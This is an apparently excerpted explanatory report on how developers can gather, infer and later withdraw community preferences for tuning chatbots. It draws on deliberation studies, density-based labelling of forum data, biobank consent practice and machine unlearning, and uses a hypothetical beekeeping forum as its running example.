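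Suppose 30 members of the beekeeping forum follow a similar procedure to discuss two answers to a beginner who has found mites. Answer A recommends chemical-free methods, and answer B recommends a legal chemical. The members decide that an answer should be clear, friendly and likely to save the hive. They also realise that the right advice depends on how many mites there are, which neither answer mentions.

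One member finds answer A slightly clearer (0.2 on the slider) and slightly friendlier (0.1) than answer B, but thinks B is much more likely to save the hive (0.9). The developer records that she prefers A because it wins on two of the three criteria. Averaging her ratings would favour B, but would give friendliness the same weight as the bees' survival. The group should decide which criteria matter most before anyone combines the ratings.

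Now suppose that 12 members end up with a label for A and 9 with a label for B, while the other 9 say that the forum has no agreed answer. The developer could handle those nine in different ways:

- **Leave them out.** A then has 57% of the remaining votes. If both answers were equally likely before tuning and β is 0.1, the ideal tuned model gives A about 95% of the time, although only 40% of the members chose it.
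- **Count them as ties.** Half of each vote goes to each answer, so A has 55%, and the tuned model gives it about 88% of the time.
- **Treat "no agreement" as a result.** Members write answer C, which tells the beginner to count the mites first, explains both treatments and says that the forum is divided. They then compare C with the other two. If 24 of the 30 prefer C to both A and B, the developer can train the chatbot to give C.

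Only the third option gives the beginner an accurate idea of what the forum thinks. Even equal scores wouldn't make the chatbot neutral, because they would leave its behavior as it was before tuning. If it already recommended chemicals 80% of the time, it would continue to do so.

Members could overuse "no agreement" to avoid difficult decisions, and an answer that lists every opinion doesn't much help someone whose bees are dying. The forum might therefore allow "no agreement" only after a discussion, and require members to say what a user should do in the meantime.

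The developer also needs to know why people give neutral ratings. Some LIVS participants said that subtle or symbolic details were hard to see in the images, which is different from disagreeing about what a good public space looks like. Separate buttons for "no difference", "I can't tell" and "we disagree" would help distinguish these reasons. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a dissertation that includes the LIVS work, argues that cities should treat neutral and conflicting ratings as a sign that people need to deliberate further. If the developer discards those ratings during training, nobody can use them this way.

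### Testing the trained model

Residents in Montreal compared images from the tuned model with images from the original. They preferred the tuned model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral roughly 1,100 times. The tuned model therefore won 70% of the judgments that favoured either model, but only a third of all judgments. Its images had clearer walkways and better seating, but did not consistently show ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages, which people with disabilities or newcomers to a city might need.

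Two people who had joined after the main workshops showed no clear preference for either model. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that this may be because they were less involved in the exchange of knowledge. Alternatively, people who have spent months helping to build a model may want it to succeed. Two people are too few to tell, but a developer could easily check by asking community members who took no part to compare the models without knowing which is which.

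The test of Collective Constitutional AI doesn't show whether the 1,002 participants would recognise the resulting model as theirs. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles in all nine categories of a standard test, and was about as good at language and mathematics. But the people who compared the finished models were paid raters from another platform, not the people who had voted, and Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its principles.

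Members of the beekeeping forum could write 50 test questions, including some about mites, before training starts and keep them from the developer until the chatbot is ready. Each camp would then check whether the chatbot describes its view fairly, and the chatbot would have to satisfy both.

### What deliberation adds and what it costs

The best evidence for deliberation is that it brings out reasons a vote wouldn't record. A CALMA participant had learned at school that Gutenberg invented the printing press, and later found out about earlier printing in Korea and China. They wanted the tutor to look beyond the West on such questions. But if an American pupil asked about "the first President", they thought the tutor should obviously say George Washington. A developer could learn from this when the tutor should give a global answer, whereas a vote for "more global context" might have led it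 to answer the question about the president strangely.

Discussion can also bring people's views closer together. Mushkani describes a study in which 28 Montreal residents rated and ranked pictures of streets, partly in small groups. Deliberation increased agreement on some criteria but left other disputes unresolved. Across Mushkani's studies, people agreed more about some visible features than about social qualities such as inclusivity.

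More agreement is not always an improvement, because quieter members may have given way. Moats and Ganguly warn that focus groups and citizens' assemblies favour the loudest people and those who take part often. Soni and colleagues suggest smaller sessions for people whom a larger group might ignore. They also had participants rank the qualities privately before and after the discussion, and Bergman and colleagues collected anonymous ratings at both points. The beekeepers could also rate their criteria privately before and after they meet. If everyone supports a criterion in the meeting but half rate it poorly in private, the forum shouldn't rely on it.

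Good discussions take time. Paying the STELA participants $150 each cost only about $6,600 in total. But a group of six with ten conversations to discuss in 90 minutes would have nine minutes for each, or a minute and a half per person. The Indian CALMA group lost part of its session to technical problems, and its members disagreed about whether they had reached a consensus. Some blamed the lack of time, and others blamed their own inflexibility. CHIRON's panels met seven times, which is probably more realistic for a subject people disagree about strongly.

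A more serious problem is that members who didn't take part in the deliberation may reject the result. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports on ten projects that tested ways to involve the public. In one, every session included a few people who strongly objected to restricting what AI assistants could answer, and majority voting produced results they strongly disagreed with. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so volunteers may not raise common objections. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

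A standard also applies to people who never accepted it. For example, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the public's principles for Anthropic's experimental model applied even when the user disagreed with them. A community should therefore publish its draft standard, including the disagreements, and give absent members time to object. Whoever has authority in the community can then adopt the standard and later ask new members to review it, as in the proposed consent assemblies.

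None of the four projects compared a standard that people had deliberated over with a survey of the same community, so it is unclear whether deliberation leads to a model that members like better or only to one that some of them understand better. A developer could find out by training one chatbot on the deliberated standard and another on the survey results, then asking members who took no part in the deliberation to choose between them.

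### When the developer can ignore the result

Deliberation may change nothing if the developer is free to disregard the outcome. OpenAI paid $100,000 to each of the ten teams in its programme, which began in 2023. Moats and Ganguly heard from members of six teams, many of whom had the impression that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results. Some suspected it already had a plan. Their article quotes Marci Harris, of the civic technology organisation Pop Vox, who called exercises without binding results "market research". It also discusses "participation washing", in which a company uses limited participation to hold off regulation.

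In OpenAI's favor, its call for proposals said the experiments would not be binding, and most of the teams that Moats and Ganguly contacted were happy with how it had treated them. OpenAI also promised to build a system for using public input, and its 2025 study led to changes in its Model Spec, though the company chose which ones to accept. Anthropic likewise kept control after its experiment with the public. Democracy Technologies noted at the time that the experimental model wasn't available to the public and that the process fell short of the usual standards for citizens' assemblies.

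The accusation that participation is only for show is fair if a company says that the public decided. It is less convincing if the company says from the start that it only wants advice, although people may then reasonably decide not to give up their evenings. The beekeepers could ask the developer to write its commitment into their agreement before the first meeting. For example, the developer might promise not to launch the chatbot until it passes the members' test.

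Two proposals from 2026 would make it harder to ignore a community without anyone noticing. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system as a voting rule that takes in a question and people's stated preferences and produces an answer. They suggest counting how often the system breaks basic principles. One is that people should never get a worse result because they took part. Another is that the system shouldn't give an answer when everyone prefers a different available one.

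The forum could try this with 200 questions. The developer would produce one set of answers with the chemical-users' preferences included and one without. If the chemical-users preferred the second set's answers to 30 of the questions, taking part would have harmed them 15% of the time. But a system that ignored everybody would get a perfect score, because its answers would never change, so the forum should also count how often members' input makes any difference. It should repeat each question too, since a model's answers vary by chance. Bachmann and colleagues have not tried their measures on a real system.

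Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, want online communities to be partners in building, testing and deploying models. Members already know the subject, have ways of settling arguments, and notice when a tool starts to cause trouble. In one of their imagined examples, volunteers who map obstacles on pavements keep changing an AI's severity ratings. A discussion reveals that they are thinking of different mobility devices, so the researchers propose a separate rating for each, which would preserve a disagreement that a majority vote would have hidden.

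The examples that Zent and colleagues develop in detail are hypothetical, but Wikipedia's editors have done some of this work. They have helped to build models that judge the quality of edits, curate the data for them and check the results. Most communities have fewer technical skills and less spare time than Wikipedia's editors, so a developer would need to provide training and pay members for testing. It should also let them stop the test without its agreement, for example if a forum finds its new chatbot giving dangerous advice about mites.

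## Inferring a community's norms from its online behaviour

Most communities will never hold a series of meetings about a chatbot, and many have nobody who could organise a survey. But a community that meets online leaves a record of what it rewards and tolerates, such as the replies members upvoted and the posts moderators left up. A developer can try to learn the community's norms from this record without asking members anything. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose a method for doing this. They tried it on forums for people with eating disorders, where asking members to rate replies could itself cause distress.

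### How the method works

The method relies on the idea that the replies a community accepts tend to resemble one another. To apply it to the beekeeping forum, a developer would:

1. Collect posts and the replies that the forum accepted. Depending on the platform, signs of acceptance include upvotes, likes, reposts or a thread that continues.
2. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it as a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together.
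3. Take a post about mites, find the most similar old posts (150 in the main tests), and look up the replies to them.
4. Measure how densely those replies cluster around each of two candidate replies.
5. Label the candidate in the denser area "preferred" and the other "rejected".
6. Train the chatbot on many such pairs with direct preference optimisation, as if a person had made each choice.

A candidate's density is the average, over the accepted replies, of

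exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance from the candidate to an accepted reply and σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. Suppose there are three accepted replies. Candidate A lies 0.5 from two of them and 2 from the third, while candidate B lies 2 from the first two and 1 from the third. With σ at 1, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.29, so the developer labels A as preferred. No beekeeper has compared A with B, or even seen them.

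### How well density predicts votes

Gerard and Volkova first checked the method on Reddit, where votes show which of two replies to a post members liked better. They name five subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) but give results for seven, including only three of those five. The denser reply was more popular 57% of the time in r/askculinary and 72% in r/askhistorians, with the other five subreddits in between. Guessing would score 50%, and a reward model trained on people's choices scored 65% to 80%. Accuracy fell in all seven subreddits when the researchers measured density against a random sample of the subreddit's replies instead of replies to similar posts.

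A small language model trained on pairs labelled by density recovered a substantial part of the accuracy of a model trained on real votes.

These results are better than one might expect from a method that ignores votes, but they don't quite show that it detects acceptance. The pool of replies in this test included both popular and unpopular ones, so density measured how typical a reply was. Typical replies do seem to get more votes, but a forum may still value an unusual reply, such as a long answer from its only bee inspector, and the method would tend to score that reply lower.

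Accuracy was also higher where the votes were more lopsided. The method is therefore least reliable for developers on subjects that divide members, such as mites.

### The eating-disorder and conflict forums

The main application used about 9.2 million Reddit posts, 1.6 million posts from specialised forums and 43,000 Twitter posts, all from eating-disorder support communities. A fourth dataset had about 8.3 million posts from communities documenting an ongoing conflict on VKontakte, a Russian social network. None of the four datasets had preference labels.

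Three AI models acted as judges. They decided which of two replies was more relevant and sounded more like the community. The figures show how often they chose the density-trained model over each alternative:

| Community | Against an ordinary chatbot | Against a chatbot shown examples of posts | Against a model trained to imitate posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75% | 66% | 54% |
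| Eating disorders, forums | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Conflict, VKontakte | 81% | 60% | 55% |

The last column matters most because it compares the method with imitating posts, the obvious easy alternative, and the advantage there is small. (For Reddit, Gerard and Volkova give 58.8% in their text but 53.8% in their table.) Human experts checked only 200 examples, with three experts for each community. The AI judges matched the experts' majority view 78% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other only moderately. The experts' check also compared a model's reply with a real one, whereas the table compares two models. The method therefore probably beats imitation, but by an uncertain amount. There is also no sign that any forum members were asked whether they would want such replies.

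The judges also did not rate safety, and a reply can sound exactly like an eating-disorder forum and still harm the person who reads it. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, trained models to imitate several groups of Twitter users and then gave each model a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The model of a group that promotes eating disorders gave high-risk answers, while the model of a group critical of diet culture gave low-risk ones, so good imitation had reproduced the harmful beliefs along with the style. The danger extends beyond experiments, since *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) cites reports that the chatbot platform Character.AI hosted pro-anorexia bots aimed at young people.

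Gerard and Volkova worked with clinicians on the data and had approval from an ethics board. They acknowledge that their method has no internal check on harmful norms, so any correction has to come from filtering the data or restricting the finished model.

The method can also produce meaningless labels. In one example, someone discussed whether pharmacies' own versions of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, were safe. One candidate reply was a supposed pharmacist's question about a shortage, and the other was a definition of the keto diet. Neither resembled anything the community had accepted in similar threads, but the method had to rank them, and it put the keto definition first.

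### Inferring preferences from a description

A developer might hope to skip training and simply describe the community to a capable model. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested this with 12,149 questions drawn from 6,919 Reddit communities. For each community, a language model wrote a profile of its identity and values from its 50 most upvoted posts, and of its way of talking from the top comments in a thread. Lin and Wei then set 17 models four tasks:

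- pick the reply that the community would like best;
- predict how its support divides among the replies;
- write a reply in the community's manner;
- work out which community produced a given pattern of support.

On the first task, the best model was right 40% of the time, whereas guessing among the roughly four options per question would score about 25%. Estimating the whole distribution of support was harder, and no model doing so identified the most popular reply more than 35% of the time. Models did worse on small communities than on large ones. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

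The best score for recognising communities was 84%, but that model kept 92% of its accuracy when Lin and Wei hid the figures for support, so it was relying mostly on the topic or the wording. A model can use those cues to identify a thread as coming from beekeepers without having learned what beekeepers prefer.

Judging a community model by how authentic it sounds can be misleading, because a model can write like a community's members without being good at identifying the replies they like. In the writing task, a panel of AI judges ranked DeepSeek-R1 clearly first, but the model came fourth from bottom at picking the reply that the community liked. The judges in the eating-disorder study were rating something close to how authentic the writing sounded.

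Training a model on a community's own data seems to help it recognise what the community values. For *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and asked models to identify the highly upvoted ones. With a plain prompt, general-purpose models missed over 80% of them, often because they marked down short jokes, swearing and references only members would understand. Given one highly upvoted comment and one ordinary comment, the best prompted model would rank the highly upvoted one higher about 62% of the time, and small models trained separately on each subreddit would do so 74% of the time. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, so the models were tested on what the communities valued then.

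### Why a developer might infer instead of asking

Inference requires no time from members. It could also work for communities that lack the money or organisation to label data, or where labelling would be harmful. Someone recovering from an eating disorder shouldn't have to read hundreds of replies about bingeing to say which are less upsetting. Outsiders hired to judge the replies instead could misrepresent the community, as Gerard and Volkova point out.

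Behaviour may also be more informative than a survey in some respects, since members might say they value careful, well-sourced answers but mostly upvote jokes. In the Reddit tests, the method needed only 50 to 1,450 pairs, depending on the subreddit, to come within 5% of its best accuracy.

However, many of the communities this argument is about are poor candidates for the method. Gerard and Volkova advise against relying on it where a community is small, polarised or changing quickly, or has harmful norms, and say that people should supervise the training directly instead. That excludes many groups that can't organise annotation, and arguably some of the eating-disorder communities in the study. The best candidate is a large, stable forum with settled norms, but such a forum could probably have run a survey instead.

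### Whose behaviour the model learns

A minority of people write most of what appears online. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) found in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* that 20% of Reddit commenters in a typical month of 2021 wrote 84% of the comments, and that about half wrote only one. Activity was more concentrated in larger subreddits. These figures leave out people who read without commenting, though they would use the chatbot too.

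Community members don't stay silent at random either. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) collected 439 survey responses from members of 12 political subreddits about subjects that members considered acceptable to discuss. People who thought they were in the minority kept quiet 72% of the time, and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. They were also less likely to upvote posts they agreed with, so counting votes instead of posts wouldn't correct for their silence. In r/politics, 74% of the shared content leaned liberal, compared with 59% of active members.

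Density-based labels could make such a gap much worse. Suppose the beekeepers are evenly divided over treating mites with chemicals, but those who use chemicals believe they are outnumbered and post half as often as the others, so they write only a third of the replies. If each camp's replies cluster equally tightly, chemical-free answers will always lie in the denser area, and the developer will label them "preferred" in every pair that compares the two approaches. The training data will then show no disagreement on the question, whereas a survey would have recorded an even split.

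Moderators also shape the record, and their preferences may differ from those of members. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compares two surveys, in which Reddit users most often said they valued the quality of content, while moderators most often wanted to encourage kind and civil behaviour. If a moderator deletes every rude but accurate answer, the developer will conclude that the forum's members object to rudeness, when perhaps only the moderator does.

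Even a vote count can be hard to interpret. Lin and Wei note that Reddit shows only a comment's net score, so they had to estimate how many votes were for and against. A score of 5 could mean 10 votes for and 5 against, which is 67% support, or 100 for and 95 against, which is about 51%. An organised group can also inflate its own votes.

Reddit Answers, a publicly available tool that searches Reddit's discussions and writes a single reply to a user's question, shows how selection can affect what outsiders hear from a community. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent it 10,000 questions, three times each. The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, and it was less likely to pick up accounts of personal experience than formal advice. When it did use personal accounts, the rewritten answer had far fewer words such as "I" and "my". Such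 accounts may be why someone asks Reddit what living with a diagnosis is like.

Gerard and Volkova acknowledge most of this. They write that "behavioral acceptance should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", because it reflects the people most able or willing to take part. Elsewhere they make the much stronger claim that acceptance signals "collective consensus". The cautious claim is the right one, since members can scroll past a reply without agreeing to it, and those who upvote a reply haven't agreed to let a company train a model on their votes. The method produces a statistic about members' behaviour, which is further from a collective decision than a survey is.

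### Removing names but keeping the label

Genomic researchers can similarly avoid asking, because the Common Rule generally doesn't require consent for research on stored samples without identifying details. Fullerton and Lee (2011), in *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, looked at what scientists did with one collection of such samples, the Human Genome Diversity Panel. It consists of cell lines grown from the samples of 1,050 people in 51 populations, which various researchers had gathered for their own purposes. When the organisers set up the panel in 2002, they checked that donors had consented to academic research, but the exact terms varied.

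The samples are labelled only with the donor's sex, the place of collection and the name of the population, not with the donor's name. Scientists could obtain them by agreeing to conditions by email, without a formal review of their plans.

Fullerton and Lee found 148 papers from 2002 to 2009 that used the panel. Most fitted the panel's original purpose, but they singled out five whose findings people might consider objectionable or stigmatising. One reported that a genetic variant linked to smoking was absent in African populations and reached a frequency of 37% in European ones. Others concerned schizophrenia, Jewish ancestry and the evolution of a gene that affects brain size. Fullerton and Lee accepted that people would disagree about whether these papers did harm. None was likely to affect a particular donor directly, but readers could attach each finding to a named population.

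The exemption has survived attempts to narrow it. Meeder and Doerr (2025) report in *Our Theater of Anonymity* that the US government proposed requiring consent for research on biological samples even when no names were attached to them, and dropped the idea after researchers objected. Officials had stressed that the requirement wouldn't cover data. Meeder and Doerr think individual consent is rarely feasible for very large collections and want researchers to engage with the affected groups instead.

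A developer could similarly argue that the beekeepers' posts are public and the usernames are gone, so there is nobody to ask. This argument is even less convincing than it is for DNA. A geneticist can sometimes remove the population label and still do useful work, but a developer who wants a model of the beekeeping forum collects the posts because they came from that forum, and so has to keep the label that exposes the group.

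Secondary use is a risk here too. Chu and colleagues also applied their screening test to a model of a group of Twitter users interested in keto and other diets. The model met all the criteria for high risk, although no member of the group had answered the questionnaire. Chu and colleagues warn that diagnosing a whole community could lead to unjustified bans or make people afraid to speak, and that a model of a community inevitably leaves out its minorities. If someone trained a model on the beekeepers' posts to answer questions about hives, an insurer could later ask it how often beekeepers ignore safety advice.

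### Safeguards that a project could still adopt

Together, the following measures would address much of the problem, though none would amount to the forum's consent. Some come from Fullerton and Lee or from Gerard and Volkova, and the rest are inferences from the evidence on who posts.

- **Announce the plan before collecting anything.** Members can then object or exclude their own posts. Gerard and Volkova recommend consulting people before deploying a model of a mental health forum, but by then the developer has already trained on their posts.
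- **Limit how much each person counts.** Suppose 20 beekeepers wrote 42 replies each about mites and another 80 wrote two each. The first group supplied 84% of the replies. If the developer uses at most five from anyone, its share falls to 38%.
- **Check the result against a private survey.** The developer could ask 200 randomly chosen members about the ten most disputed subjects. If half of them favour chemicals and the labels never do, it should discard the labels on that subject and ask members directly.
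- **Discard pairs when both candidates are far from anything the forum has accepted.** This would have caught the keto definition.
- **Have qualified people look for harmful norms.** For an eating-disorder forum, that means clinicians and people who have recovered, with the power to exclude whole topics or stop the project.
- **Control later uses.** Fullerton and Lee suggest giving participants' representatives a vote on requests for access, or sending participants regular updates and letting them withdraw from future research. They also want the public to see which requests succeeded and which failed.
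- **Use a narrow label, as HapMap did.** For example, the developer could say that the model "predicts replies similar to those on this forum from 2020 to 2026".

The developer could also use inference only to prepare a draft. It might show members 30 pairs of replies with the method's guesses and ask them to correct the wrong ones, which would take each person perhaps half an hour. On subjects where members rarely change a guess, the developer could rely on the inferred labels. It could use the pairs that members argue about to set the agenda for a proper discussion.

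## Handling withdrawal after a model has been trained

Suppose the developer has trained the forum's chatbot, and a year later one of the 200 beekeepers wants to withdraw. The developer can delete her comparisons in a few minutes, but that doesn't reverse the training, so the chatbot will keep answering as before. The same problem arises on a larger scale if the whole forum votes to leave. Biobanks can't undo finished research either, and most now promise donors less than the phrase "withdraw at any time" suggests.

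### What donors can take back

The right to withdraw began as a protection against physical harm. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Nuremberg Code, a response to experiments by Nazi doctors, let people end an experiment that had become unbearable. By the early 2000s, some international guidelines went much further and let donors demand the destruction of stored samples. Guidelines for epidemiology from 2009 were more cautious, requiring researchers to stop collecting data about anyone who withdrew but letting them keep what they already had if they had made this clear at the start.

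Biobank research is done on samples and data, not on the donor's body, so withdrawal mostly means forbidding future uses. Collection is the easiest thing to stop. When Melham and colleagues reviewed UK Biobank's terms, participants could choose among no further contact, no further access to their medical records, and no further use of anything they had given. *Study Profile of the Iwate PGS Assessment and Risk Communication (PARC) Study* describes three similar levels in a current Japanese project on genetic risk scores, which must dispose of samples and data when a participant chooses the strictest level.

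Samples are harder to deal with. UK Biobank promised to destroy them at its strictest level of withdrawal but warned that it might not be able to trace every remnant. A psychiatric biobank in Munich, described in *Biobanking in everyday clinical practice in psychiatry*, lets people choose between destruction and anonymisation. Communities may want their samples back instead, as the Havasupai did, and returning them can take years. Kabata reports that a researcher collected 833 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth in 1985. The Nuu-chah-nulth learned in 2000 that their blood had been used in unrelated studies, and the samples arrived back at the University of British Columbia in January 2004. Soares and colleagues want researchers and communities to agree on a procedure and timetable for returns, and on how to consult the family of a donor who has died.

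A biobank can delete data from its own systems but has less control over copies. HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, deletes the data and destroys the material of anyone who withdraws, but projects already under way keep what they have. AWI-Gen, a study of heart and metabolic disease in Africa, can't remove data after submitting them to an international repository, according to *Genomic and environmental risk factors for cardiometabolic diseases in Africa*. Published results stay as they are, since nobody can remove one person's information from a completed analysis.

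The right to withdraw still has value despite these limits, but donors need to hear about them before they agree. *Research Ethics Recommendations for Whole-Genome Research*, a 2008 consensus statement, states that the right still applies when wide sharing makes it hard to honour. *The ethical aspects of exposome research*, a review of ethics in research on environmental exposures, cites the argument that scientists must be honest about how much they can destroy.

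### Samples that nobody can find

Some donors can't withdraw at all, because nobody knows which sample is theirs. The 1000 Genomes Project put people's whole genomes online for anyone to use. Under its *Consent Form* (2008), researchers recorded no names and gave samples no code that could identify the donor. They also collected more samples than they needed and destroyed the extras, so that not even the donors could be sure they were in the database. Anyone who signed therefore accepted that withdrawing a sample would be "impractical" and that they could never remove its information from the databases. IGSR, the organisation that now looks after the data, says on its page *The 1000 Genomes Project* that all the project's collections followed this model wording.

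The new samples for HapMap had no names either. The project's Utah donors were the exception, because researchers had kept their names since the 1980s and could ask them for new consent. *Guidelines for Biobanking of Bone Marrow Adipose Tissue and Related Cell Types* cites a UNESCO committee's rule for both situations: researchers should follow a donor's wishes unless they have irretrievably lost the link between donor and sample.

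The same measure that protects donors' privacy can also prevent them from withdrawing. A developer has to choose between privacy and withdrawal before collecting any data. One compromise is to store each beekeeper's comparisons under a code and let the forum's committee keep the list that connects codes to names. A member could then ask the committee to withdraw her code without the developer learning who she was. If the committee destroyed the list after two years, a later leak would do less harm, but individual withdrawal would no longer be possible. Annotators should know the destruction date when they sign up.

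Anonymisation, which the Munich biobank offers as an alternative to destruction, would do little to help a beekeeper who objects to what the chatbot tells people. Her comparisons would still shape its answers and carry the forum's label.

### When the community leaves and a member wants to stay

Communities can sometimes withdraw samples when individuals can't. The 1000 Genomes consent form has an optional sentence, for places with a community advisory group, that lets the group request withdrawal of all the community's samples if scientists use them in ways that conflict with the form and that the community finds unacceptable. The NIGMS Human Genetic Cell Repository's *Policy for the Responsible Collection, Storage, and Research Use of Samples* (2004), which governs a collection at Coriell, requires researchers to discuss a similar option with a community beforehand. In both documents, the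 option applies when samples are used in ways that break the agreed terms. HapMap also let an advisory group act because a substantial part of the community had changed its mind.

When samples have no names, a community's withdrawal applies to every donor, because the repository can't identify the samples of those who want to stay. In the 1000 Genomes Project, donors in places with an advisory group could at least read about this in the consent form. But the NIGMS policy calls for a group of only about six to eight people and lets them decide how to settle disagreements. A narrow majority of such a group could in principle end research that most donors still supported.

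A recent study in Ibadan suggests that whether people accept a small group deciding for them depends partly on how much time has passed. In *When does broad consent expire?*, Ikhane, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews and discussions with six members of the HapMap advisory board there, 20 other residents and five bioethicists. The discussions concerned a new use of the old samples, making stem cells, rather than withdrawal. Several participants thought the board could give permission on behalf of donors who could no longer be found. One board member added that if less time had passed, researchers should contact the donors themselves. A bioethicist wondered whether asking the board was sufficient at all. Some of the researchers had worked on HapMap, so participants may have been reluctant to criticise it.

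A developer who keeps codes doesn't face this all-or-nothing choice. If the forum withdraws, everything done in its name should stop, including the chatbot, the reward model and any use of its label. Members who still want to contribute can do so as individuals, but the developer has to ask them again, because they first agreed on terms the forum negotiated. The forum's decision should still cover anything that members have no right to give away on their own. If members never accepted the body that claims to speak for them, as may be true of some San organisations, its withdrawal shouldn't bind them.

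The people who stay will rarely be typical of the group. Suppose 60 of the 200 beekeepers want to remain, and 45 of them prefer answers that recommend chemicals for mites. In the data, support for chemicals rises from 45% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. The developer could describe the remaining data as the preferences of 60 individual beekeepers, but not as those of the forum.

Individual withdrawals can have the same effect even if the forum stays in. At the start, 110 of the 200 members preferred chemical-free answers and 90 preferred chemicals. If 30 of the 110 leave, the majority prefers chemicals, by 90 to 80 (53%). Losing 30 participants would barely affect a biobank of half a million, but here it reverses the result. Members should still be free to leave the dataset, so the developer should tell the committee how many people have left from each side and recruit replacements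 before training again.

### Where the comparisons have gone

To honour a withdrawal, a developer has to trace the withdrawn comparisons through everything it made from them. The costs below are rough judgments because they depend on the model's size and how well the developer kept its records.

| Where the comparisons went | What the developer can do | Cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own dataset | Delete the records and the backups | Very low | A note of which codes have left |
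| Copies that other people downloaded | Take down the public version; ask known recipients to delete theirs | Low | Copies whose owners refuse or whom nobody can identify |
| The reward model | Fit it again without the records and delete the old one | Low to moderate | Nothing, if no copies have left the company |
| The tuned chatbot | Go back to the version from before tuning and tune it again | Moderate for a forum's chatbot, high for a general assistant | Answers it has already given; weights that others downloaded |
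| Models trained on the chatbot's answers | Retrain the ones the developer controls | High | Models that outsiders trained, which the developer may not know about |

Deleting only the reward model changes nothing for users, because the developer needs it only during tuning and the chatbot keeps what it has learned. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had destroyed the data and the reward model while the chatbot behaved as before.

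Public copies of preference data are the closest match to the genomes in open databases. A developer could publish a list of withdrawn codes so that honest users can drop those records, but anybody with an old copy could use the list to see which members had left and what they had said. It's safer to release data only to people who give their names and to write to them privately about withdrawals, though someone still has to check the replies.

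Models trained on the chatbot's answers are the hardest to trace. The beekeepers' comparisons can't be deleted from these models because they were never in their training data. The only real protection is the original agreement's ban on such training, together with a record of which of the developer's own models were trained on the answers of which others.

### Retraining

The surest way to remove someone's comparisons from a model is to retrain it from scratch without them. Researchers use the retrained model as the standard for judging every method that takes less computation, but the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls such retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models.

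Most of the expense of training a model from scratch comes in the early stage, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. Preference data usually come in near the end, so a developer who has saved a copy of the model from just before that point can retrain from there without the withdrawn data. This should be fairly routine for a forum's chatbot with a few thousand comparisons. It is much more expensive for a general assistant, because the developer may also have to repeat every later stage of training and retest the whole model.

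The developer can save money by handling withdrawal requests in batches. If 12 beekeepers leave at different times over a year, it could retrain twice instead of 12 times, provided members know how long they may have to wait. It also has to keep the saved copy and a record of which comparisons went into which version. Without these, even a willing developer would have to restart training from a much earlier point.

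If the original model had already learned from the forum's public posts, retraining from the saved copy won't remove what it learned from them.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to approximate a model retrained without the withdrawn choices, using less computation. The basic method reverses part of the training by adjusting the reward model to make those choices less probable.

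Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, worked out a version of this for preference data. Existing unlearning methods for language models remove particular texts, whereas a preference record compares two responses, and the chatbot produces only one response at a time. They therefore unlearned the records from the reward model first and then tuned the chatbot again with the corrected scores. (This obstacle may be smaller with direct preference optimisation, which tunes the chatbot on pairs.)

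The method worked well for its intended purpose of finding the records behind a model's bad answers and reducing their influence. On prompts that had produced bad answers, the corrected models beat the originals 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, task and judge. All the judges were AI models, and the models they judged were small by current standards, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters.

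Liu and colleagues wanted to keep whatever good the records did elsewhere, so they held the chatbot close to its old behaviour on prompts it had answered well. A beekeeper who withdraws needs the influence of her records removed, but this method would deliberately preserve part of it. Answers can also improve while the records still influence the chatbot.

Running training backwards can also go too far. In the earlier dilution example, answer A leads by 1.18 points with the small community's data included and should lead by 1.39 without them. Unlearning raises the lead, but the basic method has no built-in way to stop at 1.39. If the developer continued until A led by 3 points, the reward model would predict that people choose A 95% of the time, when even the rest of the population chooses it only 80% of the time. The community's data would still influence the model, but in the opposite direction.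 A developer can calculate the right stopping point in this example, but would have to retrain a real model without the community's data to find it.

In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that unlearning takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and much less than the full RLHF process. They also removed 150 groups of 32 unwanted examples, one group at a time, from a Llama 2 model. They used groups because a single example had almost no effect on the model. Some removals brought the model closer to people's preferences and others took it further away.

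Their examples were responses that a model shouldn't give, not the judgments of people who had left, so the results apply only loosely here. But they suggest that it could be almost impossible to tell from the chatbot's answers whether the developer had honoured one beekeeper's withdrawal. A whole community's withdrawal should be easier to detect, and could make the model better or worse for those who remain.

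### How anyone could check

Evidence that a model has forgotten something is often weaker than it looks. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge, in one case with just one more training step. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) warns that without reliable tests it is hard to tell whether a model has truly forgotten. Most of this work concerns facts and texts, and much less of it addresses whether a removed preference can come back.

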